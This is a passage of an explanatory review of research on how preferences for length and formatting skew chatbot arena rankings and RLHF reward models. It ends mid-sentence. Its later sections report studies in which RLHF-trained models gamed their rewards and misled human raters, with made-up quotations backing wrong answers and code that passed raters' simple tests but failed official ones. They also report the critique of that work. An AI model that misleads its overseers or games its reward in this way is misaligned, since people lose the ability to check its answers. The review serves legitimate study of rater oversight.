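Suppose every answer contained equal amounts of bold text and lists, so that both differences were always the same number, x. Their combined contribution to the formula would be:

γ_bold × x + γ_lists × x = (γ_bold + γ_lists) × x

If bold text and lists always appeared together, researchers could estimate only the sum of their coefficients. The data would look the same whether voters cared only about bold text, only about lists, or about both. The features actually overlap only partly, so researchers can estimate the coefficients separately, but each estimate depends on what else is in the formula. That is why the figure for bold text in the French votes fell from 27% to 19% and then to 11%.

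The votes Huang and colleagues collected show how unstable the split between presentation and content can be. The table gives their γ coefficients for both rounds of voting, alongside the values Arena published in 2024.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| List items | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Headings | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Bold text | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

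Bold text seems to matter in the first round and not at all in the second, but the estimates are so uncertain that voters' preferences may not have changed. The 95% interval for length in the first round, for example, runs from −0.04 to 0.37. These coefficients are better evidence that presentation as a whole is associated with winning than they are about any one feature.

The same problem arises with features that nobody measured. If complete answers are usually longer and the formula doesn't measure completeness, the coefficient for length will include some of the effect of completeness. An arena could solve this by randomly changing the markup of otherwise identical answers, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend, but not by measuring more kinds of formatting.

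### Do adjusted rankings measure ability better?

In the French data, the joint adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Ratings changed less than ranks, with a correlation of 0.931 between the raw and jointly adjusted ratings, so some of the large jumps in rank probably happened because many models have similar ratings.

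People's existing beliefs about the models may make GPT-5.3 look more plausible at the top, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that do not use votes. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of AI ability, covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation with the arena, where 1 would mean the same order, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the joint adjustment.

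Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but each difference could be due to chance. The smaller benchmarks had only 10 to 17 matched models. The Epoch comparison did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, so we can't tell from it whether their large moves were improvements.

The experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Across their ten chatbots, benchmark progress correlated at 0.73 with the raw human ratings and at 0.72 with the adjusted ones.

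These comparisons do not show that removing the influence of formatting brings a ranking closer to independent measures of ability, which we would expect if formatting only misled voters. One possible reason is that more capable models also tend to organise their answers better, so the adjustment removes useful information along with any bias. However, the benchmarks are an imperfect test, because most score a fixed answer and give no credit for a clear explanation. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which is sensible while nobody knows which is more accurate.

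### Llama 4 Maverick

Rankings also give companies a reason to tune models to voters' tastes. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in the arena in April 2025 differed from the one it released to the public. Meta's launch announcement advertised a score of 1417 for this "experimental chat version", and LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results for review and updated its rules.

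The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell from second place to fifth with style control on, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported. The publicly released version ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Length and basic formatting probably do not explain the whole gap between the two versions, since the experimental version dropped only three places when the rankings were adjusted for them. Tone, emojis or better content could account for the rest. The episode shows that a company can gain many places by optimising for votes, but these rankings do not measure whether voters missed more errors in the experimental version's answers.

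### Votes for answers with bad citations

Researchers can tell whether voters notice a fault only if they know which answers have one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closer to this in *Search Arena* by checking citations. They collected about 12,650 votes on answers from models that search the web. Longer answers and answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it.

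Supporting citations were associated with winning the vote (γ = 0.29), and irrelevant ones almost as strongly (γ = 0.27). Either coefficient corresponds to about a 57% chance of winning an otherwise even match. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with the vote.

These results suggest that many voters did not check the citations or did not care whether they were relevant. They do not show that voters accepted false claims, because a true claim can have an irrelevant citation. Longer answers also tend to contain more citations of every kind, so a preference for complete answers could explain part of both coefficients.

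Researchers who voted on answers about scientific literature reacted differently. *SciArena* (2025) describes 20,832 votes from 102 researchers who had an hour of training and saw answers in plain text, without bold or bullet points. Answers with supporting citations were more likely to win (γ = 0.155), and answers with irrelevant or contradicting citations were more likely to lose (γ = −0.154). The coefficient for length was 0.14, compared with 0.33 in Search Arena. The voters' expertise, their training, the plain text and the type of question could each explain the difference.

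Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these researchers' votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. Once they accounted for how varied the citations were and how much content each answer had that the other lacked, length no longer had a significant link with winning. One standard deviation more of this unique content raised the chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points. This fits the idea that these voters rewarded what an answer added rather than its length.

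In SciArena's own analysis, answers with more citations were slightly more likely to win, but in the reanalysis one standard deviation more citations lowered the chance of winning by 3.5 points. This reversal is another sign of how much the estimates depend on which other variables are in the formula. Experts do sometimes favor longer answers. In a separate set of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training, Hou and colleagues found that one standard deviation of extra length raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points.

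### Completeness or a missed error?

Suppose someone asks how to renew a passport. One answer gives the form and the fee, and the other adds the photo requirements and the waiting time. If both answers are correct, the longer one is probably better. If the longer one gives the wrong fee and the user doesn't notice, the arena records the same vote. So we can't tell from a link between length and winning whether the longer answers were better or contained errors that users missed.

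With independent correctness labels, researchers could use preference votes to study whether presentation makes errors harder to detect. The most useful votes would be on pairs with exactly one correct answer. Researchers could then test whether people choose the correct answer less often when the wrong one is longer or more formatted. Ideally, they would write a plain and a polished version of each wrong answer with the same claims, so that extra content could not explain the difference.

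The French results suggest how large the effect might be. Suppose voters pick the correct answer 71% of the time when both answers have the same formatting, and one standard deviation more bold text really does raise an answer's odds by 19%, whether or not it is correct. Voters would then pick the correct answer about 74% of the time when it has the extra bold text and 67% of the time when the wrong answer has it. The latter is about four more wrong choices per 100 votes than when the formatting is the same.

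In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji deliberately put flaws in answers and studied how crowd workers, experts and language models compared them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A voter who prefers a detailed answer with a false claim to a short correct one may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and still found the answer more useful. Factual errors also had little weight in the quality scores that Hosking and colleagues studied, and the same two explanations are possible there. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask voters which errors they noticed as well as which answer they preferred.

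*SciArena* also reports that three of its authors reviewed 133 votes from the wider research community and judged 12 (9%) to be wrong. Twelve votes are too few to show whether length or citations caused the wrong votes, and a vote can be wrong for reasons other than a factual error.

Existing arena data could provide a larger test. By a rough keyword count, the French collection contains 1,472 votes on mathematics and 9,749 on code. Graders can often check these answers by comparing them with a known solution or running the program. They could grade both answers without seeing the vote, keep the pairs in which only one is correct, and compare how often voters chose the wrong answer when it was longer and when it was shorter.

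## How does training turn a slight preference for style into a strong one?

Even if raters choose the longer of two answers only 56% of the time, a model trained on their votes can end up writing long answers almost every time. During training, extra length slightly raises the reward of every answer, so the answers all get longer until a penalty or a length limit stops them.

### A worked example

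Suppose a model's answers differ only in length, and their lengths follow a bell curve. Let the reward be 0.2 × z, where z is the number of standard deviations by which an answer is longer than average. Two randomly chosen answers differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the longer one wins about σ(0.2 × 1.13) = 56% of votes.

RLHF usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a strength, b, multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that strikes the best balance:

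new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / b)

The sign ∝ means that we rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For a bell curve of lengths, this gives:

exp(−z² / 2) × exp(0.2z / b) ∝ exp(−(z − 0.2/b)² / 2)

The right-hand side is a bell curve with the same spread as before, but the average length has moved by 0.2/b standard deviations.

| Penalty strength b | Shift in average length (standard deviations) | New answers longer than the old average | Votes for a new answer over an old one |
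|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 84% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 4 | over 99.9% | 69% |

If the original answers averaged 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, the new average at b = 0.1 would be 300 words. Nearly every new answer would be longer than the old average, yet raters would choose a new answer over an old one only 60% of the time. A company looking only at the votes would see a modest improvement and could miss how much longer the answers had become.

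For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a table, the same formula multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(c/b), where c is the reward for the feature. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) derives this factor. With c = 0.2, the answer with the feature wins 55% of votes. With b = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, so a feature that half of the original answers had would appear in 88% of the new ones.

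The example assumes that training reaches the best balance, that length is unrelated to quality, and that reward rises linearly with length, even for answers much longer than any the raters saw. The last assumption probably doesn't match people's preferences. In the French arena votes, extra length mattered much less among answers that were already long. Training with a reward model that learned a linear relationship from mostly short answers would therefore keep lengthening answers after people had stopped wanting more.

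Ferrara and colleagues tested whether training amplifies a preference for a feature unrelated to quality. They added signatures to pairs of answers and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour certain first names. When two answers differed only in the name, one favoured group of names won about 67% of the votes. After training, a small model signed with those names 99% of the time, up from 52%.

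### Length in real training runs

The best-known measurements come from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama-7B, now a very old model, on three datasets. WebGPT uses human ratings of long answers, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD uses synthetic labels made by prompting a model for better and worse replies.

The labels favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. A high correlation can arise without a strong preference for length if the reward model has learned little else. This seems to have happened on WebGPT, where the model agreed with the labels on only 61.5% of test pairs. On most training pairs, the reward models gave the two answers similar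 scores. When the scores clearly differed, the longer answer mostly scored higher, even when the label favoured the shorter one.

Training then made the answers longer. The table also includes two newer sets of experiments. Ferrara and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model but with the same kind of penalty. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained two models on scores from the reward model RM-Mistral-7B.

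| Experiment | Average length before | Average length after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | +130% |
| Singhal and colleagues, Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | +27% |
| Singhal and colleagues, RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | +59% |
| Ferrara and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 289 tokens | 385 tokens | +33% |
| Ferrara and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 310 tokens | 378 tokens | +22% |
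| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 274 words | 331 words | +21% |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 301 words | 318 words | +6% |

The newer increases are mostly smaller, but we can't attribute this to better training because the models, data and starting lengths all differ. These experiments show that models adopt a style that raters or reward models favour, but they don't show that people miss more errors in the new answers, because nobody was asked to find errors.

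### How much of the gain was length?

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. Gains within a bin can't come from answers moving to a longer bin. These gains made up only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit, so training had less room to lengthen them.

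The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer was to a target length. Language models then compared the resulting answers with those from the original model.

| Dataset | Wins after normal RLHF | Wins after training on length alone | Wins for the longest of eight original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
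| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Training on length alone did about as well as normal RLHF, which suggests that these reward models added little beyond a preference for length. But the raters' preference for longer text does not fully explain the gain in wins. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers from the original model was longer than the length-trained model's answer but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Consistent with this, removing the penalty lowered the win rate to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

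The worked example predicts that tripling the penalty will cut the lengthening to a third. When Singhal and colleagues tripled it, the increase in length fell from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT, but only from 54 to 47 on Stack, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The formula describes a perfectly optimised model, whereas real training runs can end well short of that or run into a length limit.

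Training does not strengthen every preference in the labels. Ferrara and colleagues used 30,847 judgments from 227 real annotators, who favoured long answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally, choosing each around 73% of the time. Training the smaller model made its answers 96 tokens longer. After adjusting for length, the share of formatted answers rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. Still, the model had learned something about the formatting preference, since it predicted the annotators' choices better when two answers differed in formatting.

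### Reward models that now punish length

Developers know about length bias, and some have overcorrected for it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

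An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. It was evidently responding to length and would probably favour a padded wrong answer too, though the researchers padded only correct ones. Several of the four newer models (three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI) had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length.

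A reward model that penalizes padding in mathematics can still give longer answers higher scores elsewhere. On a broader benchmark, scores from one of the Skywork models had a correlation of 0.27 with length. Both results can hold if padding a finished solution adds nothing but long answers to open questions often contain more useful material.

All five reward models gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to the same wrong answers with a hedge. When the correct answer had a hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on these scores could remove hedges that help people catch errors. In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, readers followed fewer wrong answers when some answers opened with a first-person hedge.

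### Balancing the labels

The most direct correction is to change the training data. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in length. They then dropped surplus pairs so that the preferred answer was longer by a given amount, such as 20 tokens, as often as it was shorter by that amount. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs can't predict which answer was preferred from length alone.

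| Dataset | Correlation of score with length, before → after | Agreement with labels, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70.0% → 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80.0% → 73.1% |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the length bias but left a reward model that was hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, the bias survived. Balancing worked best on Stack, where the model trained with the balanced reward wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the original 203, and simulated raters chose them over the normal RLHF answers 57% of the time. But balancing throws data away. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead generate new pairs designed to separate the quality of the content from its wordiness.

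Wang and colleagues kept all their pairs but weighted them differently, based on estimates of how each pair affected the reward model's performance on RM-Bench. This benchmark has a right and a wrong answer to each question, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons, the styles match in the Normal ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the Hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three kinds of comparison.

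Reweighting raised accuracy on the Hard comparisons from 42.4% to 56.6% but lowered it on the Easy ones from 87.6% to 73.6%. Some loss on the Easy comparisons was intended, because the style bias had been raising accuracy there. Accuracy on the Normal comparisons barely changed, from 70.6% to 69.1%. The reward model relied less on style but did not get better at recognising wrong answers.

### Penalising length or scoring it separately

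A second approach doesn't change the reward model but subtracts an amount from its score. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared two such methods with their own in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 for each character. Length regression estimates the typical score for answers of similar length and subtracts that instead. Their own method finds the neurons in the reward model whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words repeated from the question. It then sets those neurons to their median values.

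| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| GRM, uncorrected | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| GRM, length regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
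| GRM, fixed neurons | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |

Length regression nearly removed GRM's style bias but reversed FsfairX's, so that FsfairX did best when the right answer was the plainer one. A correction therefore needs testing on each reward model. Shinoda and colleagues cite as an advantage that their method avoids losses on the Easy comparisons. But it also left most of the gap between Easy and Hard, so it avoided the trade-off largely because it changed little.

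Whether a length penalty improves the final model also depends on how one measures improvement. When Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to label data for training Llama 3 8B, the penalty made the trained model's answers 28% shorter. It also lowered the rate at which a language-model judge preferred them to GPT-4 Turbo's, from 47% to 40%. But when this win rate was statistically adjusted for length, the penalty raised it from 38% to 44%. As with style control in arenas, it is unclear which figure is closer to what users need.

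Length penalties can also stop training from working. When Singhal and colleagues added one during RLHF, the reward failed to improve on two of their three datasets. On the third, RLCD, answers were shorter than with normal RLHF, but simulated raters chose them only 44% of the time.

Another design gives the reward model two output scores and trains their sum to predict the preference labels. Training pushes one score to follow length and keeps the other uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length score and uses the other for RLHF. This avoids choosing a penalty per character but, like length regression, it can remove some of the reward for completeness.

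### Editing the reward model's internal signals

Fein and colleagues removed length from the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes just before the final score. They averaged these numbers over many padded correct answers, did the same for concise ones, and took the difference. This gives a direction, p, that represents wordiness. For a new answer with internal numbers h, they subtracted the part that lies along p:

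h_new = h − (p · h) × p

The reward model then computes its score from h_new. This correction reduced the preference for wordiness in the DeBERTa model and the preference for brevity in the newer ones. When the researchers used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The method did not work for the bias towards agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model had judged correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The reward models then favoured the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as lower scores for answers that agreed with users who were right.

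Liu and colleagues edited only the final step, which turns the internal numbers into a score. They prepared separate edits for features such as length, formatting, confidence and emojis. For each new dataset, they chose the edits for the features that most affected the scores, without using its labels. The table gives average accuracy across five reward models.

| Benchmark | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
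| RM-Bench, Hard comparisons | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% |

Arena-StyleConflict uses arena votes in which style favours the answer people rejected. The original reward models agreed with people on only a third of these pairs, and even after editing, their average agreement was about chance. Results on such pairs also need careful interpretation, because a reward model can improve on them simply by favouring plain answers, as FsfairX did after length regression.

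When trained with the edited reward, Qwen3-4B wrote answers averaging 285 words, compared with 331 under the original reward, and a separate language model rated their quality at 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. Llama-3.2-3B's answers shortened from 318 words to 291 with almost no change in rated quality. In at least these two cases, most or all of the extra length under the original reward was unnecessary.

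### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Removing the reward for one feature can change others, because features are correlated. In the bell-curve example, a reward of s per standard deviation of length moves a second feature by r × s/b standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the two features in the original model's answers. Suppose shorter answers tend to sound more confident, with r = −0.3. If b = 0.1, a net penalty of 0.1 per standard deviation of length would shorten answers by one standard deviation and raise confidence by 0.3 standard deviations, even though confidence is not part of the reward.

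Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern in real training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. They tested three penalty strengths, with four runs at each.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
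| AUC of stated confidence for telling right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

The authors conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence, a failure they call reward bias substitution. But confidence rose only slightly, while accuracy fell sharply, and sounding surer doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. The penalty may also have removed useful content, such as reasoning the model needed to reach the right answer. Lamparth and colleagues treat that as a separate failure, overcorrection, and suggest applying the correction at several lower strengths as a partial test for it. If a weaker version improves true quality, the full correction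 was just too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something useful.

Ferrara and colleagues found that a published length correction for DPO shortened answers but increased formatting. At its recommended strength, the correction cut answers to an average of 138 tokens, less than half the original model's average, while the share with Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. At a quarter of that strength, answers stayed close to their original length, but the model now favoured the shorter answer when two answers differed in length.

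Benchmarks can miss these failures. Lamparth and colleagues retested length regression on five reward models and found that the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when all questions were pooled. But training compares answers to the same question, and within questions the four newest models now gave longer answers lower scores. Three of them favored shorter answers more strongly than they had previously favored longer ones. The pooled correlation didn't show this because it mixed differences between questions with differences between answers to the same question.

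Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the same corrected reward model improves one original model and harms another, because length and quality are correlated differently in the two models' answers. A developer therefore has to use the corrected reward to train a model, or at least to select answers, and then measure several features of the results. None of the 30 published works on corrections that they surveyed reported enough information to rule out these failures.

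Even a perfect test of this kind needs a definition of true quality, which preference labels can't supply. Ferrara and colleagues propose a version of DPO that estimates how strongly annotators favour length and keeps that preference out of the trained model. It removed about half of the lengthening. But they also prove that the labels look the same whether length has real value or all the annotators share a bias towards it. More labels of the same kind would not settle the question, so a developer has to decide how much to value length or find other evidence, such as independent checks of which answers are correct.

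## Does training on human approval make a model's errors harder to catch?

In the main experiment on this question, people accepted far more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF than before it, although the model's accuracy stayed about the same. The extra approval went almost entirely to wrong answers, so people had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Critics later found that the training for one of the two tasks had left out most of the text needed to answer the questions, so the results for that task are weak evidence about ordinary training. The results for the other task are stronger evidence.

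### Three rewards and two kinds of rater

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared two small and now old models before and after RLHF, one on reading questions and the other on programming problems. The reading questions, from the QuALITY dataset, were about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Llama-2-7B had to choose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test for its problem, 34 on average.

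The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model based on people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question and the other with a general reward model based on arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest official tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule's correlation with human ratings was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's ratings (0.63).

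In the main study, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the full passage available. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgements. No rater saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

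### Where the extra approval went

| Task and reward | Approval | Judgements that were wrong | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

False acceptance rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, which the paper's summary writes as percentages. In relative terms, raters accepted about 60% more wrong outputs after training in both cases. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. Each comparison used about 100 such questions, so the increases have standard errors of about 7 points if each output received one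 judgement.

The table also lets us work out whether raters had simply become readier to accept everything. Let A be the share of outputs they accepted, E the share they misjudged and c the share that were correct. Then:

right and accepted = (A − E + c) / 2

wrong and accepted = (A + E − c) / 2

Correctness barely changed, so we can treat c as constant and calculate the changes from A and E.

| Task and reward | Right outputs accepted, per 100 outputs | Wrong outputs accepted, per 100 outputs |
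|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 5 fewer | 11 more |
| Reading, general reward | 1 more | 8 more |
| Programming | no change | 14 more |

If raters had simply become more willing to accept answers, both columns would have risen. Instead, they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so making them stricter would mostly have led them to reject right answers. With the task-specific reward, they misjudged 58.5% of the answers to the reading questions, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

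Most raters made more errors in judging the model's output after the model was trained: 71% and 76% in the two reading comparisons, and 90% in programming. The programming result is the least certain, with only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049. Less effort doesn't explain the increase in errors, because the students who rated programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained.

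### Better arguments for wrong answers, and programs that pass easy tests

Before training, the reading model's arguments often exposed its errors. They would start by defending one answer and end up supporting the other, or quote evidence unrelated to the chosen answer. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their fallacies harder to spot. Its invented evidence was also more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Earlier experiments suggested that contradictions help readers catch errors, and this training seems to have removed some of those contradictions.

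The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first. The trained model's programs also had fewer obvious faults, such as reading past the end of a list. They were harder to follow, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on testing. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The rater rejected the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests.

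Only some of these features are presentation. Invented evidence adds new claims, and a program that passes different tests behaves differently. Code structure is presentation, since a programmer can reorganise a program without changing what it does. Wen and colleagues did not vary the features separately, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from length, layout or tone. Researchers could measure the effect of unreadable code by rewriting the same faulty programs more clearly and giving both versions to raters.

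Training could make raters accept many more wrong programs without making the programs any harder to read, if more of the wrong programs pass the raters' simple tests. Suppose 30 of 100 wrong programs pass these tests before training and 60 of 100 pass afterwards. A rater who accepts every program that passes will then accept twice as many wrong programs.

An automated detector did not make up for the raters' mistakes. Wen and colleagues trained one to detect faulty programs from a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty programs (AUC 0.993), but was not much better than guessing on the RLHF model.

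### Rewarding correctness instead

To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers increased much less than with the original rewards. Training had rewarded the reading model only for its choice of answer, so its explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. Raters of the programs became more confident and better calibrated.

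However, rewarding a model for correct answers does not guarantee that people can check its work. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct final answers, the models solved more problems, but people with limited time found the solutions difficult to evaluate. Such a reward does not encourage a model to persuade people of wrong answers or to explain correct ones clearly.

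### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the story. Each received the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. The original paper's appendix lists these inputs, but the paper calls its method a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't discuss the omission.

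The model in training didn't get the whole story either, because the code cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, it judged that about 86–88% of the cut stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In most cases, the model could then only guess and make its guess sound convincing. In their reruns of the original code, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

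The researchers then repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories, the newer Llama 3.1 8B and changed prompts. In a third version, they kept Llama 3.1 8B and the changed prompts but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model being trained.

| Version | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | about 50% | Yes |
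| Full stories, newer model, changed prompts | 72%, up from 49% | No |
| Cuts restored, newer model, changed prompts | near chance (50%) | No |

The large gap between the last two rows shows that access to the story mattered a lot. When the model and the reward model could both use the facts, training made the answers more accurate. The cuts alone don't explain the original pattern, because it didn't reappear when the cuts were reintroduced. The newer model or the prompts must have contributed, but Chandna and colleagues didn't test these separately. Their prompts marked which quotations came from the story, a safeguard borrowed from research on debate, which could have reduced the reward for invented evidence.

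The last column is also a stricter test than the original claim requires, because a model can become more misleading while its accuracy stays the same. In the original experiment, accuracy hardly changed. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so their results don't show whether the third version misled people. They also reran only one of the three training set-ups.

The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the article from the reward model to imitate a rater who has too little time to check a long text. They added that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also stressed that they never instructed the model to deceive people or deliberately rewarded it for doing so.

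The comparison with hurried raters is only partly convincing. A rater with three minutes and the full passage can look up a suspicious quotation and will sometimes catch an invented one, which a reward model without the passage can never do. A rater's lack of time also doesn't explain why the model being trained should lack the information to answer. It's fair to point out that there was no deliberate deception, but that doesn't make the training conditions typical.

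### What survives for reading and for programming

The critique does not undermine the human measurements for the reading task. The raters had the full passages and did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. The result shows that training can produce more persuasive wrong answers when the reward can't check the facts and the model mostly can't find them, but not that RLHF usually does this. The corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and we don't know whether people would catch those errors. They could be more convincing than the original model's, even though there are fewer of them.

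The programming result holds up better. According to the critique, the experiment's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most descriptions were complete, and even the critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reward also contained some real information about correctness, though too little. A developer who trains on a few easy tests could plausibly get the same result, although using all 34 tests would give a much better reward. The main weakness is that the study used only ten students and one model.

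### When raters see only part of the work

The missing story is an extreme case of a more general problem. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what a model did. Let G be the real value of a piece of work. A rater who sees only some of it imagines what might have happened out of sight, and averages the value over those possibilities. Call this average G_obs. When raters compare two pieces of work, the Bradley-Terry formula then applies to how good they look:

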